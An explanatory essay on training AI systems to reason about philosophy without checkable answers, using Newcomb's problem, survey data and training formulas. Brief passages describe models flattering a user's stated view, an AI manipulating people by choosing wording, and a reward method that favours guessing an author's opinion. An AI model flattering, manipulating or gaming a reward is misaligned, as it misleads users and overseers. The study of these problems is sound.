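# Training AI systems in philosophy without verifiable answers

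## What feedback a model learns from, and what philosophy lacks

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from feedback. During training, some signal marks an output as better or worse, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make better outputs more likely. This works very well where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, point to rapid progress on those tasks by models that reason at length before answering. Philosophy is harder to train for because most of its questions have no answer that anyone can check.

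Cooper and colleagues call such questions conceptual. Nobody can realistically find the true answer to a conceptual question, and there is no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress on it by considering arguments. Ethics and free will are their standard examples. The Riemann hypothesis is a hard unsolved problem in mathematics, but it is not conceptual in this sense because mathematicians agree on what would settle it.

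The practical reason to want AI systems that reason well about conceptual questions is that they will meet cases nobody foresaw. Working out how a concept such as honesty applies to an unfamiliar case is philosophical work, as Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues, and AI systems will often have to do it without help. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and wrote the essay in his own name.)

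### A sum and a dilemma

One small mathematics problem is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. Since 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor can contain zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s, and zero or one 5. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors, and anyone can check the answer by listing them.

The philosophical question is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969, and Nozick restated it in 1974 for Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in *Scientific American*. A Being has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including choices in this situation. Box 1 always holds $1,000, and box 2 holds either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only box 2. Before the player chooses, the Being makes its prediction. It puts the million in box 2 if it predicts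 that the player will take only that box, and leaves box 2 empty if it predicts that the player will take both or leave the choice to chance. The player knows all of this, and the Being knows that the player knows. What should the player do?

One argument compares average payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right. Taking only box 2 yields *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000. Taking only box 2 yields more once *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. At *p* = 0.99, it yields $990,000 on average, while taking both yields $11,000.

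The opposing argument is that the million is already either in box 2 or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or $1,000 instead of nothing). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the problem as a conflict between two standard principles, maximizing expected utility and dominance (choosing the option that comes out ahead whatever the facts are). Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would take only box 2 and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

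An obvious repair is to allow the dominance argument only where the choice is no evidence about what is in the boxes. Nozick formulated this repair himself, then rejected it because of cases like the following. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but choosing the university would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick thinks everyone will find it wild to choose baseball for that reason, since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. But he also warns against relying too heavily on this example, because whatever makes it clear and the choice of boxes difficult might be a reason to decide the two cases differently.

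That exchange is a fair example of the skill, and very little of it shows in the final answer, "both" or "only box 2".

### Four kinds of signal

Training usually begins with the model learning to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of human writing. This works well enough for counting the divisors of 360, because most people who write down an answer write 24 and readers correct the rest. On Newcomb's problem, the model instead learns how popular each answer is. A model that matched Gardner's correspondents exactly would take only box 2 in 60% of its answers, and one that matched professional philosophers would modestly favour taking both boxes.

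Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote for it to reproduce. Prediction and demonstration are both imitation learning, but somebody has picked the demonstrations. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their quality and variety can be uneven. Demonstrators can pass on a skill, such as counting divisors, or a position they hold, such as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, along with a way of arguing for it if the demonstration is good.

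Human preference is a looser signal. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the idea as a function that gives a high reward when most people think a response is good. Asking people about every response would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any output. They then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to raise its score. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in this order, after an initial round of demonstrations, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents much the same sequence as the standard recipe. A rater can check the answer "24" by doing the sum. With an essay in favour of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the rater can judge whether it is clear and whether it addresses the lost million, but the rating will probably also depend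 on what the rater would do with the boxes, and the reward model receives only the rating.

Verifiable rewards do away with the rater. A program compares the output with a known answer, or runs it through a proof checker or a test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects, and gives the quantity that training tries to make small, here slightly abbreviated:

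$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{verify}(y, y^*)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *y* is the model's answer and *y\** the reference answer. In the simplest case, "verify" is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. 𝔼 is the average over many questions and attempts. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference model. For the divisor problem, *y\** is 24, and the trainer needs nothing else. One weakness of this method is that an answer that reaches 24 through a mistake still gets the full reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work on penalizing spurious steps that a right-or-wrong reward would let through. According to the same survey, verifiable rewards fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks, where no program can establish correctness.

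Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer to use as *y\**. Training a model by having it play the game against a program that acts as the predictor, and rewarding it with its winnings, would very probably produce a one-boxer. But choosing that reward already takes a side, because two-boxers accept that one-boxers should expect to end up richer and still think taking one box is a mistake. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, notes that the expected difference in wealth is uncontroversial, while whether one *should* take one box remains highly controversial. Two-boxers hold that taking only box 2 is a sign that the player is rich but doesn't make the player rich, because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

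### Feedback poverty

Feedback poverty is the lack of a trustworthy signal of whether a learner's answer or reasoning was right. The term covers several different problems, and it matters which of them a subject has, because money or time can solve only some.

Feedback is scarce when competent judges exist but are few and slow, and a developer with a budget can hire more. Feedback is noisy when each judgment is unreliable but the errors vary in direction, so averaging more judgments helps. If the errors all go in the same direction, averaging only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Feedback is late when it is good but arrives after training ends.

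Contested feedback is worse because the judges disagree about the standard itself. In a discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a post by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI and philosophy, a reply defending the post's concerns says that humans often can't recognize good philosophy, citing the popularity of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers. A two-boxer would take the same fact as a sign that the profession is doing reasonably well. Adding raters won't settle this disagreement, because averaging their judgments only shows how many of them are in each camp.

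Feedback may also be absent altogether. Carlsmith illustrates this by comparing ethics with forecasting. In 2025 nobody could easily grade the predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, because the events hadn't happened. But a forecaster can practise on shorter-range questions, or on old forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and apply the skill to longer-range ones. In ethics, Carlsmith says, no such data ever arrive. People can find out how moral opinion has shifted and where it has settled, but this doesn't show whether it settled in the right place.

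One commenter on Wei Dai's post thinks philosophers could get feedback if they sought it. The commenter argues that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Physicists get that contact by building particle accelerators, the commenter says, and philosophers might get it by founding a company or an institution and learning from failure. When asked which philosophical questions this had ever cleared up, the commenter named practical decision-making and personal values. That seems believable, but only up to a point. One-boxers and two-boxers on Newcomb's problem can both run companies, and it is hard to think of a business result that would count against either view.

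### What can still be checked

Some properties of a philosophical argument can be checked. One is validity, which means that the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true. Once somebody has put an argument into formal notation, a proof checker can test it for validity. Cooper and colleagues give an example of how little this may achieve. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. This argument is valid, but it is also supposed to derive a moral conclusion from two purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers hold to be impossible. It fails to do that because the second premise implies, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. A reader has to notice this, because the proof checker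 tests only validity.

Fidelity to a text can also be checked, with some care. Nozick wrote that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the actions, but he wrote it in order to reject it. A model that attributed the view to him would be wrong, even though it could produce the quotation. Factual premises are easier to check. Whether a given experiment causes pigs pain is a question for a physiologist, even if what follows morally is not. In the theory of voting, Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a set of axioms is inconsistent, which has a definite answer, from the conceptual question of whether a formal definition captures what people mean by a fair outcome.

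A trainer could reward all of this, and a model that never misquoted or committed a fallacy would be worth having. But both arguments about the boxes pass all these checks.

### The comparison with bad hands

In early 2024, image generators were notorious for drawing hands with four or six fingers, or with two thumbs. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai went through the usual explanations for these errors and asked which also applied to philosophy.

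| Factor | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training examples | Scarce | Scarce |
| Unhelpful examples | Most hands in pictures are tiny and low in resolution | A lot of text labelled "philosophy" is no help |
| Share of the training data | Low | Low |
| Making more good examples | Easy: photograph more hands | Neither quick nor easy |
| Explicit understanding of the subject | Anatomy holds no basic mysteries | Poor |
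| Recognizing success | Anyone can see a bad hand | Difficult |

Wei Dai concluded that philosophy shares what made hands difficult for image generators at the time but lacks everything that would eventually make them easy. He was right about hands, which image generators can now mostly draw correctly.

The last row of the table probably matters most. If people could easily tell good philosophy from bad, they could sort the existing text and commission more of the good kind, and the shortages in the rows above would become largely a matter of money. One commenter on the essay asks who would judge what is good. If a model wrote superbly in the style of Jacques Derrida, philosophers in the analytic tradition, which prizes explicit argument, would call the result bad philosophy. A committed phenomenologist would say the same of a model trained to please analytic philosophers. Wei Dai proposes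 first working out what both kinds of philosophers are actually doing. Otherwise, he supposes, developers will filter the training data by their own taste and everyone else will hope the results are good.

He also worries about partial success. In 2024 almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy. If the systems came to seem better without improving enough, their flaws might be less obvious than a six-fingered hand in an image. Many more people might then trust them, and it could be hard to talk those people out of it.

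### No working definition of success

Thane Ruthenis argues in his prize-winning competition essay, *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, that recognition is so hard because philosophy lacks an operationalization, a set of formal or nearly formal definitions that people could use to derive methods and judge whether an attempt had succeeded. Without one, he says, nobody knows how to break a philosophical project into parts or train an AI system on it.

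His own candidate is that philosophical reasoning consists in finding the concepts that let people study a part of the world piece by piece. Call the detailed facts *L*₁ to *L*ₙ and the proposed concepts *H*. The concepts are good if, once *H* is known, the details carry almost no further information about one another:

$$P(L_1,\dots,L_n \mid H) \approx \prod_i P(L_i \mid H)$$

For a spinning gear, for instance, *H* would include the speed of rotation and the material. Once you know those, examining one fragment of the gear gives you almost no further information about the others. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning materials released, fails the test because it needed positive mass in some materials and negative mass in others to fit all the experiments.

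On this account, a solved philosophical problem leaves philosophy and becomes a science, as happened with physics and psychology. If that is right, feedback is scarce in philosophy partly because the questions that remain are those nobody has yet found a way to test. The idea is attractive, but the definition doesn't yet supply a training signal. Chemists could refute the phlogiston theory because they could weigh things, and it isn't clear what the equivalent measurement would be for Newcomb's problem. In ethics, as Ruthenis grants, somebody must first decide which moral reactions to count as data and which to discard, and that decision is itself an "ought".

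### Three things to train for

So far "good at philosophy" has covered at least three different aims. The first is reaching true conclusions. If two-boxers are right about Newcomb's problem, a model that always answers "both" achieves this aim on that problem, even if it can't give a reason or solve the next puzzle. The second is skill in argument, which includes finding the strongest case for a position and spotting flaws in an opponent's case. A skilled arguer can defend either choice of boxes, so rewarding this skill may not make a model's conclusions more accurate, and may make them less accurate if judges are more easily impressed than informed.

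Carlsmith has a third aim, which he calls human-like philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. As he roughly describes the practice, a philosopher proposes an analysis, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it on cases. Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief, but most people feel that this person doesn't know the time. The philosopher then revises either the analysis or the judgment about the case, and continues until principles and judgments fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. If there are philosophical truths, reflective people could presumably still endorse something false, so this aim is different from reaching true conclusions. It is also different from winning the approval that raters give an answer on first reading.

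Carlsmith distinguishes the capability for such reasoning from the disposition to use it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, so he worries more about the disposition. A system might know how people would extend the concept of honesty to a new case and still extend it differently. Solving this problem depends on evaluation, because trainers can't reliably instil a disposition that they can't recognize.

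His main example is manipulation. Direct brainwashing is an obvious case, but nobody has a worked-out account of when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. An AI system much better than people at predicting their reactions would face this question all the time. It couldn't always settle the question by asking people, because it might foresee that one wording would get a yes and another a no. Choosing the wording would then already involve deciding what counts as manipulation. Human approval is a poor training signal here because manipulators are good at getting approval.

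### If some questions have no right answer

Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because he thinks some philosophical questions may have no objective answer. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable, only different ways that different people would accept after thinking about it. He suspects the same is true outside ethics, such as when scientific change leaves it open whether an old concept still applies.

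For questions of that kind, the first aim, true conclusions, no longer applies. Neither does the common hope that a good enough reasoner will find the answer for itself. Different intelligent species might well converge on the same mathematics, or on the same way of judging whether a new technology is safe, and a model might pick up those methods because they work in many places. It would have no such reason to adopt a specifically human way of extending moral concepts. Carlsmith compares teaching it to bringing someone up in a culture. The model would have to learn what people would endorse, so human judgments would be more than a stand-in for a hidden truth. They would still be imperfect evidence, because people seldom reflect for long before they answer. People also disagree, and might continue to disagree after any amount of reflection. Carlsmith treats the question of whose philosophy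 to teach as parallel to the question of whom an AI system should be aligned to, and leaves both open.

He also thinks all this can be overstated. When it becomes unclear whether a concept covers a case, the case often matters less too. Somebody who values life need not worry about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. A commenter on Wei Dai's post sees more urgency, arguing that if there is no right way to do philosophy, people can't leave it to smarter systems to discover one and should work out which ways they endorse before they delegate. Carlsmith would put off much of that work until there are safe AI systems to help with it. He makes an exception for manipulation, because the systems that are supposed to help will expose people to it.

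## Imitating what philosophers have written

Philosophers have been writing for well over two thousand years, so imitation is the easiest training signal to obtain. But a model can become very good at predicting what philosophers write without getting any better at identifying which of them are right.

### What the training minimizes

A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy. It is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next:

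$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i})\Big]$$

Here *P* is the distribution of the training text, π_θ is the model, *t*ᵢ is the *i*-th token and *t*₍<ᵢ₎ is all the tokens before it. Training on demonstrations works the same way. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as the log-probability of an expert's reasoning and answer, given the question.

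The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part is the entropy of the text, or its unpredictability, which training doesn't change. The second part measures how far the model's distribution is from *P*. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model produces each continuation exactly as often as it appears in the training text.

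The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, gives some numbers to try this on. For Newcomb's problem, 39.0% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31.2% favoured only box 2, and 30.2% gave some other response. (A few chose more than one.) Without the last group, the split is 55.6% to 44.4%. Suppose the training text consisted of nothing but these verdicts, and let *q* be the model's probability of answering "both". The loss is then

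$$-0.556 \ln q - 0.444 \ln (1-q)$$

which is lowest at *q* = 0.556, where it equals 0.687. A model that answered "both" with 99% confidence would have a loss of 2.05, about three times as much. It would pay this price even if two-boxers are right, because the formula has no term for truth.

### What temperature does to a divided profession

Developers can adjust how adventurous a model's answers are with a setting called temperature, *T*. If the model gives answer *k* the probability *p*ₖ, its probability after the adjustment is

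$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, the most probable answer becomes more probable, and as *T* approaches zero the model gives only that answer. The table applies the formula to the philosophers and to Gardner's readers, who favoured one-boxing by 89 to 37.

| Temperature | Philosophers: "both" | Gardner's readers: "only box 2" |
|---|---|---|
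| 1 | 56% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% |

So the same procedure turns one body of text into a fairly committed two-boxer and the other into a one-boxer with hardly any doubts. Neither model has learned any decision theory between the first row and the last. (In a real system the adjustment applies to each token separately, so the effect on the verdict of a long essay is less tidy than this.)

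### When a copy can beat its teachers

Favouring the commonest answer is sometimes an excellent idea. The Marquis de Condorcet showed why in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If *p* is 0.6, the majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. But if *p* is 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

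Sampling from a model at low temperature is in effect such a vote among the people who wrote its training text. In the Transcendence experiments of 2024, researchers trained a model on records of chess games between weak players, and at low temperature it played better than any of them. Weak players blunder in many different ways, so the sound move in a given position can still be the most common one. The vote doesn't help in positions where most weak players would make the same mistake. The researchers could also check whether the model had improved by seeing whether it won its games.

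Are philosophers' errors independent? Nobody can check directly, since that would require knowing which answers are errors. But it is possible to see what would follow if they were. If every voter is independently right with probability *p*, and the two answers start out equally likely, a lead of *m* votes gives odds of

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$$

in favour of the leading answer. The philosophers divided 418 to 334, a lead of 84. If each of them had only a 55% chance of being right, the odds in favour of two-boxing would be about 21 million to one. Gardner's readers gave one-boxing a lead of 52, which by the same reasoning is about 34,000 to one in its favour. It is very hard to believe that both groups consist of independent judges who do better than chance. At least one of them is probably worse than chance, or its members are making the same mistake for the same reasons.

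Even a small amount of shared influence does a lot of damage. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgments of *n* people is only as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand philosophers are worth about ten, and adding another thousand makes almost no difference.

Surveys of philosophers show signs of shared influence. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) reports that 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers. Either most of the specialists are wrong or most of their colleagues fail to accept the truth. Perhaps the specialists know the arguments better. But if theists are more likely to take up the subject, the specialists' agreement is weak evidence for theism.

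In the same data, physicalism (the view that everything is physical) correlates with atheism at about 0.52 and with naturalism about philosophical method at about 0.62. These correlations don't necessarily reflect shared errors, since physicalism might be a good reason to be an atheist. But if physicalism is false, many philosophers have probably gone wrong on several questions at once. Some influences affect nearly everyone, and averaging philosophers' answers won't remove a bias they all share. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) cites studies in which philosophical judgments varied with birth cohort, personality, and the wording and order of the questions.

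However, philosophers don't simply divide into two parties. In the full survey, the strongest correlation that Shi and Haupt report between professional background and a philosophical position is 0.29. In their own sample, the six main dimensions of disagreement together account for only 22.4% of the variation in answers. So some errors probably do cancel out, most likely those that differ from author to author, such as a misquotation or an invalid step. A model trained on thousands of discussions of Newcomb's problem could well state the dominance argument more accurately than most of those discussions do, but it would be much less likely to avoid an assumption that they all share.

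### How faithfully models copy philosophers

All this assumes that a model reproduces the distribution of philosophical opinion, which is only roughly true. Unlike a survey, which counts each person once, a training set gives more weight to people who write more, so a philosopher who has written twelve books counts for far more than one who has written two articles. It also includes what students and people on internet forums have written about Newcomb's problem. And philosophers write many pages about views they reject, so the amount of text about a view is a poor guide to its popularity.

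Polls are also incomplete. The organizers of the 2020 survey invited 7,685 philosophers, and 23% completed it. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,430 placed themselves in the analytic tradition, so a model that matched the survey perfectly would mostly match the views of analytic philosophers.

The prompt matters too, because a model predicts what comes next based on what came before. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* describes a 2023 experiment on flattery in language models. In one test, a user introduces herself as Matilda Farnsworth, a philosophy professor in Scotland who believes in a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience), and asks for the model's view. A second model then judges whether the answer matches hers.

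A model's agreement with a professor who accepts a priori knowledge wouldn't prove flattery, since 72.8% of the surveyed philosophers accept it too. Testing the model with a professor who denies it would be more informative. Still, a model that had only learned to predict text would likely agree with either professor, because text that opens with someone's convictions usually continues in line with them.

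Later training changes the distribution again. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that training a model to be less toxic, more accurate and more responsive to requests may shrink the set of answers it is likely to give. That isn't bad in itself, but it becomes a problem when the range of views people encounter also shrinks.

*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test posted on LessWrong, asked five systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how they would answer the survey's core questions if they had opinions. One set of answers included the B-theory of time (no moment is objectively "now"), switching the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, the correspondence theory of truth, and the view that vagueness comes from language. It also included the view that zombies, beings physically just like people but without consciousness, are conceivable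 but impossible. Each of these is the most common answer among philosophers, although fewer than 40% accept the ones on time and zombies. A few answers to a single prompt are weak evidence, but they are what the temperature formula predicts.

### Simulated philosophers

Two more systematic studies asked models to impersonate particular people. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The statements, such as "Electrons exist" and "General relativity is a true theory", were about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, play each of the 535 participants. For a physicist, the prompt gave the field, type of work and years of experience. For a philosopher, it gave the person's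 stated position in the realism debate, which makes imitating the philosophers much easier.

The model's mean rating for a statement differed from the physicists' mean by an average of 8.4 points and from the philosophers' by 8.9. But the simulated answers were much less spread out, with standard deviations that were on average 14.7 points smaller than the physicists' and 12.2 points smaller than the philosophers'. Human ratings were often spread evenly across the scale or concentrated at one end, while the model's clustered around a middle value. The simulated participants were also less likely than the real ones to agree with both realist statements and their opposites, an inconsistency that a faithful simulation would have reproduced.

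Shi and Haupt ran the most direct test of the PhilPapers questions. They collected profiles of 277 philosophers, listing their specialisms, interests and doctoral institutions, and had seven models answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), then measured how much answers to the same question varied and how strongly a philosopher's background predicted the answer.

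| Respondents | Average variance within a question | Strongest correlation between background and view |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every simulated philosopher. The right-hand column suggests that the models also stereotyped philosophers by exaggerating real tendencies. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the simulations, the average gap was 68.9 points.

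Some of these comparisons are weakly supported. The real philosophers left 81% of the questions blank, and the sample had fewer than five specialists in some of the fields where the models seemed to exaggerate most. Shi and Haupt also ran the models at temperature 0, which itself removes some variety from the answers.

Work on political surveys suggests that a higher temperature would not restore the missing variation. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated Americans with real ones who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real respondents crossed the scale's midpoint between the two rounds in 8.1% of cases. With one of the two main models, the standard simulations did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, and making the answers noisier did not fix the simulated public's structure. Real publics vary because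 people differ from one another and mostly stay that way, whereas a higher temperature makes each simulated person less predictable. A simulated philosopher who switches between one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem adds variance to the sample without representing any real philosopher.

The narrowing also occurs outside philosophy. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to questions about ethics and immigration were less varied than human answers on every item, and one sampling method kept only 23.9% of the human variance. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that on an abortion question, in 80% of demographic subgroups, fewer than 5% of the simulated people gave an answer other than their subgroup's most common one. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28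 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and found that the simulated people's views were much more tightly connected to one another than real people's.

More training on philosophers' positions doesn't obviously help. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers of 226 philosophers, teaching it to prefer each philosopher's real answer to its opposite. The correlations between questions became closer to the human ones, but the variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher now gave the same answer. Shi and Haupt don't know whether the cause was the small training set of 3,434 examples, overfitting, or the method itself, which may push a model towards a single "correct" position.

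### Sounding like Dennett

A developer could avoid the problem of averaging by training a model to imitate one good philosopher. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues tried something like this in 2023 by training GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked people to pick out Dennett's own answers to philosophical questions from among the model's. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, describes the imitations as convincing, particularly to non-specialists, but says that professionals could detect subtler differences.

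That was impressive for GPT-3, but the test measured how closely its answers resembled Dennett's. Dennett had already worked out his views on free will and defended them in decades of writing that the model could draw on. To sound like him, it had to reproduce his positions, favourite comparisons and tone. It didn't have to identify mistakes in those positions or answer objections he had never considered. An expert might also recognise the model's answer by a phrase Dennett would never have used, regardless of how good the argument was. A model that improved on Dennett's arguments could do worse on this test, because the improvements would distinguish its answers from his.

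### Rewarding reasoning that makes a text likely

Some newer methods use human text less literally, letting a model reason in its own words and rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer easier to predict. Native Reasoning Training, developed by Wang and colleagues, needs a question and a reference answer, but no demonstration of the reasoning and no program to check the result.

The model first writes a piece of reasoning, *z*. The procedure then feeds in the reference answer one token at a time and records *c*ᵢ, the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th token after reading the question, the reasoning and the earlier part of the answer. A simple reward would be the average of these probabilities. Wang and colleagues warn that easy tokens, which the model could have predicted anyway, can dominate this average, so that empty or trivial reasoning earns a high reward. One of their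 alternatives gives more weight to the difficult tokens:

$$R(z) = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{c_{i,\text{base}}}$$

Here *c*₍ᵢ,base₎ is the probability of the same token with no reasoning. The procedure subtracts the reward for empty reasoning and sets any negative result to zero. It then takes the results from several attempts at the same question, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Attempts with a final value above zero become more likely. The same update trains the model to predict the reference answer directly, so ordinary imitation remains part of the method.

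Suppose the question is Newcomb's problem and the reference answer is the single word "both", from one philosopher who two-boxes. The probabilities in this example are invented. Without reasoning, the model gives "both" a probability of 0.30.

| Reasoning | Probability of "both" afterwards | Reward above empty reasoning | Score within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boxes are already filled, so taking both always yields $1,000 more | 0.80 | 1.67 | +0.42 |
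| People who take only box 2 end up richer on average | 0.10 | 0 | −1.38 |
| The person who wrote this answer is a two-boxer | 0.95 | 2.17 | +0.96 |

The line of reasoning that earns the highest reward is a guess about the author. The dominance argument also earns a reward, but only because it leads to the author's conclusion. If a one-boxer had written the reference answer, the second line would have beaten the first. Adding references from both camps would again reward arguments by headcount, since arguments for two-boxing would earn a reward about as often as a two-boxer had written the reference.

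This matters less when the reference answer is the number of divisors of 360, because that answer is right and a correct calculation is a good way to make it predictable. On a contested question, the method trains a model to find reasons for an opinion that somebody else has already chosen. Historians of philosophy use this skill to reconstruct why Kant or Hume held a puzzling view, and lawyers use it to argue for their clients, but it doesn't help a model decide whether the opinion is true.

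Wang and colleagues want to avoid human-written reasoning partly because it can carry human biases into the model, but a philosophical reference answer can carry them too. They trained models of three to eight billion parameters on 200,000 question-answer pairs from a general collection and report better results on reasoning benchmarks than with ordinary imitation or earlier methods of this kind. Those gains are encouraging for subjects where the reference answers are mostly good, but they don't show how well the method works when the reference answer is disputed.

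The model would probably learn more from a longer reference. If the reference were a whole essay that included an objection and a reply, the model would be rewarded for reasoning that anticipated both. But the essay's author would still decide which objections deserved a reply.

### Copying the method instead of the verdict

An obvious reply is that philosophers write down more than their verdicts. In a 5,000-word article on Newcomb's problem, the verdict may take up a dozen words. The rest consists of cases, distinctions, objections and replies, and the model is trained to predict all of it. Keeping track of the argument helps it predict how a paragraph continues after "But suppose the Being is only 60% accurate". A model trained on thousands of such articles could learn to propose a principle, look for a case where it goes wrong, and revise it, as Nozick did with his gene example.

 

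This reply is strong if the aim is skill in argument, since the survey figures don't show that a model can't learn to handle objections by imitating people who disagree about the conclusion. But imitation copies bad arguments as readily as good ones, and philosophers disagree about methods as well as conclusions. In the 2020 survey, 70.9% counted conceptual analysis among the most useful methods, while 49.5% said the same of philosophy that relies on intuitions and 29.0% rejected it. More philosophers rejected experimental philosophy (35.9%) than favoured it (32.6%).

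Published work also leaves out much of how philosophers reach their conclusions. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 philosophers at American universities about how they work. Many said their ideas begin with something that bothers them in a conversation or a text. They develop these ideas by explaining them to colleagues, who make them justify what they had taken for granted. Some also rehearse both sides of the conversation in their heads. Published articles omit most of the attempts that philosophers abandon along the way.

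The same philosophers didn't think the models of the time, such as GPT-4, could reliably help with this kind of thinking. They found the models too neutral and detached, and too passive to pursue a question on their own. One called them "cowardly", though those models are now long out of date. Philosophical articles are seldom neutral, so imitating them should have made the models more opinionated. Their blandness probably came from later training.

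Carlsmith proposes collecting examples of philosophical reasoning at the level of the best humans and training on them. He is especially interested in reasoning "in practice", which means working out how a concept or principle applies to a live case. Most academic papers offer broader theoretical argument instead. He also wants examples from the areas where mistakes would matter most, such as manipulation.

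Such an example might concern an adviser helping a frightened patient decide about an operation. The adviser knows that a story about another patient's recovery would persuade her far more than survival statistics, and wonders whether telling it would be manipulative. A good demonstration would show him comparing the case with clearer ones, asking whether the patient would object if she knew why he had chosen that story, and perhaps deciding to tell it along with a less happy one. This would give the model an example of how someone reasons from a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case. Survey answers leave out that reasoning, and journal articles present only a tidied version of it.

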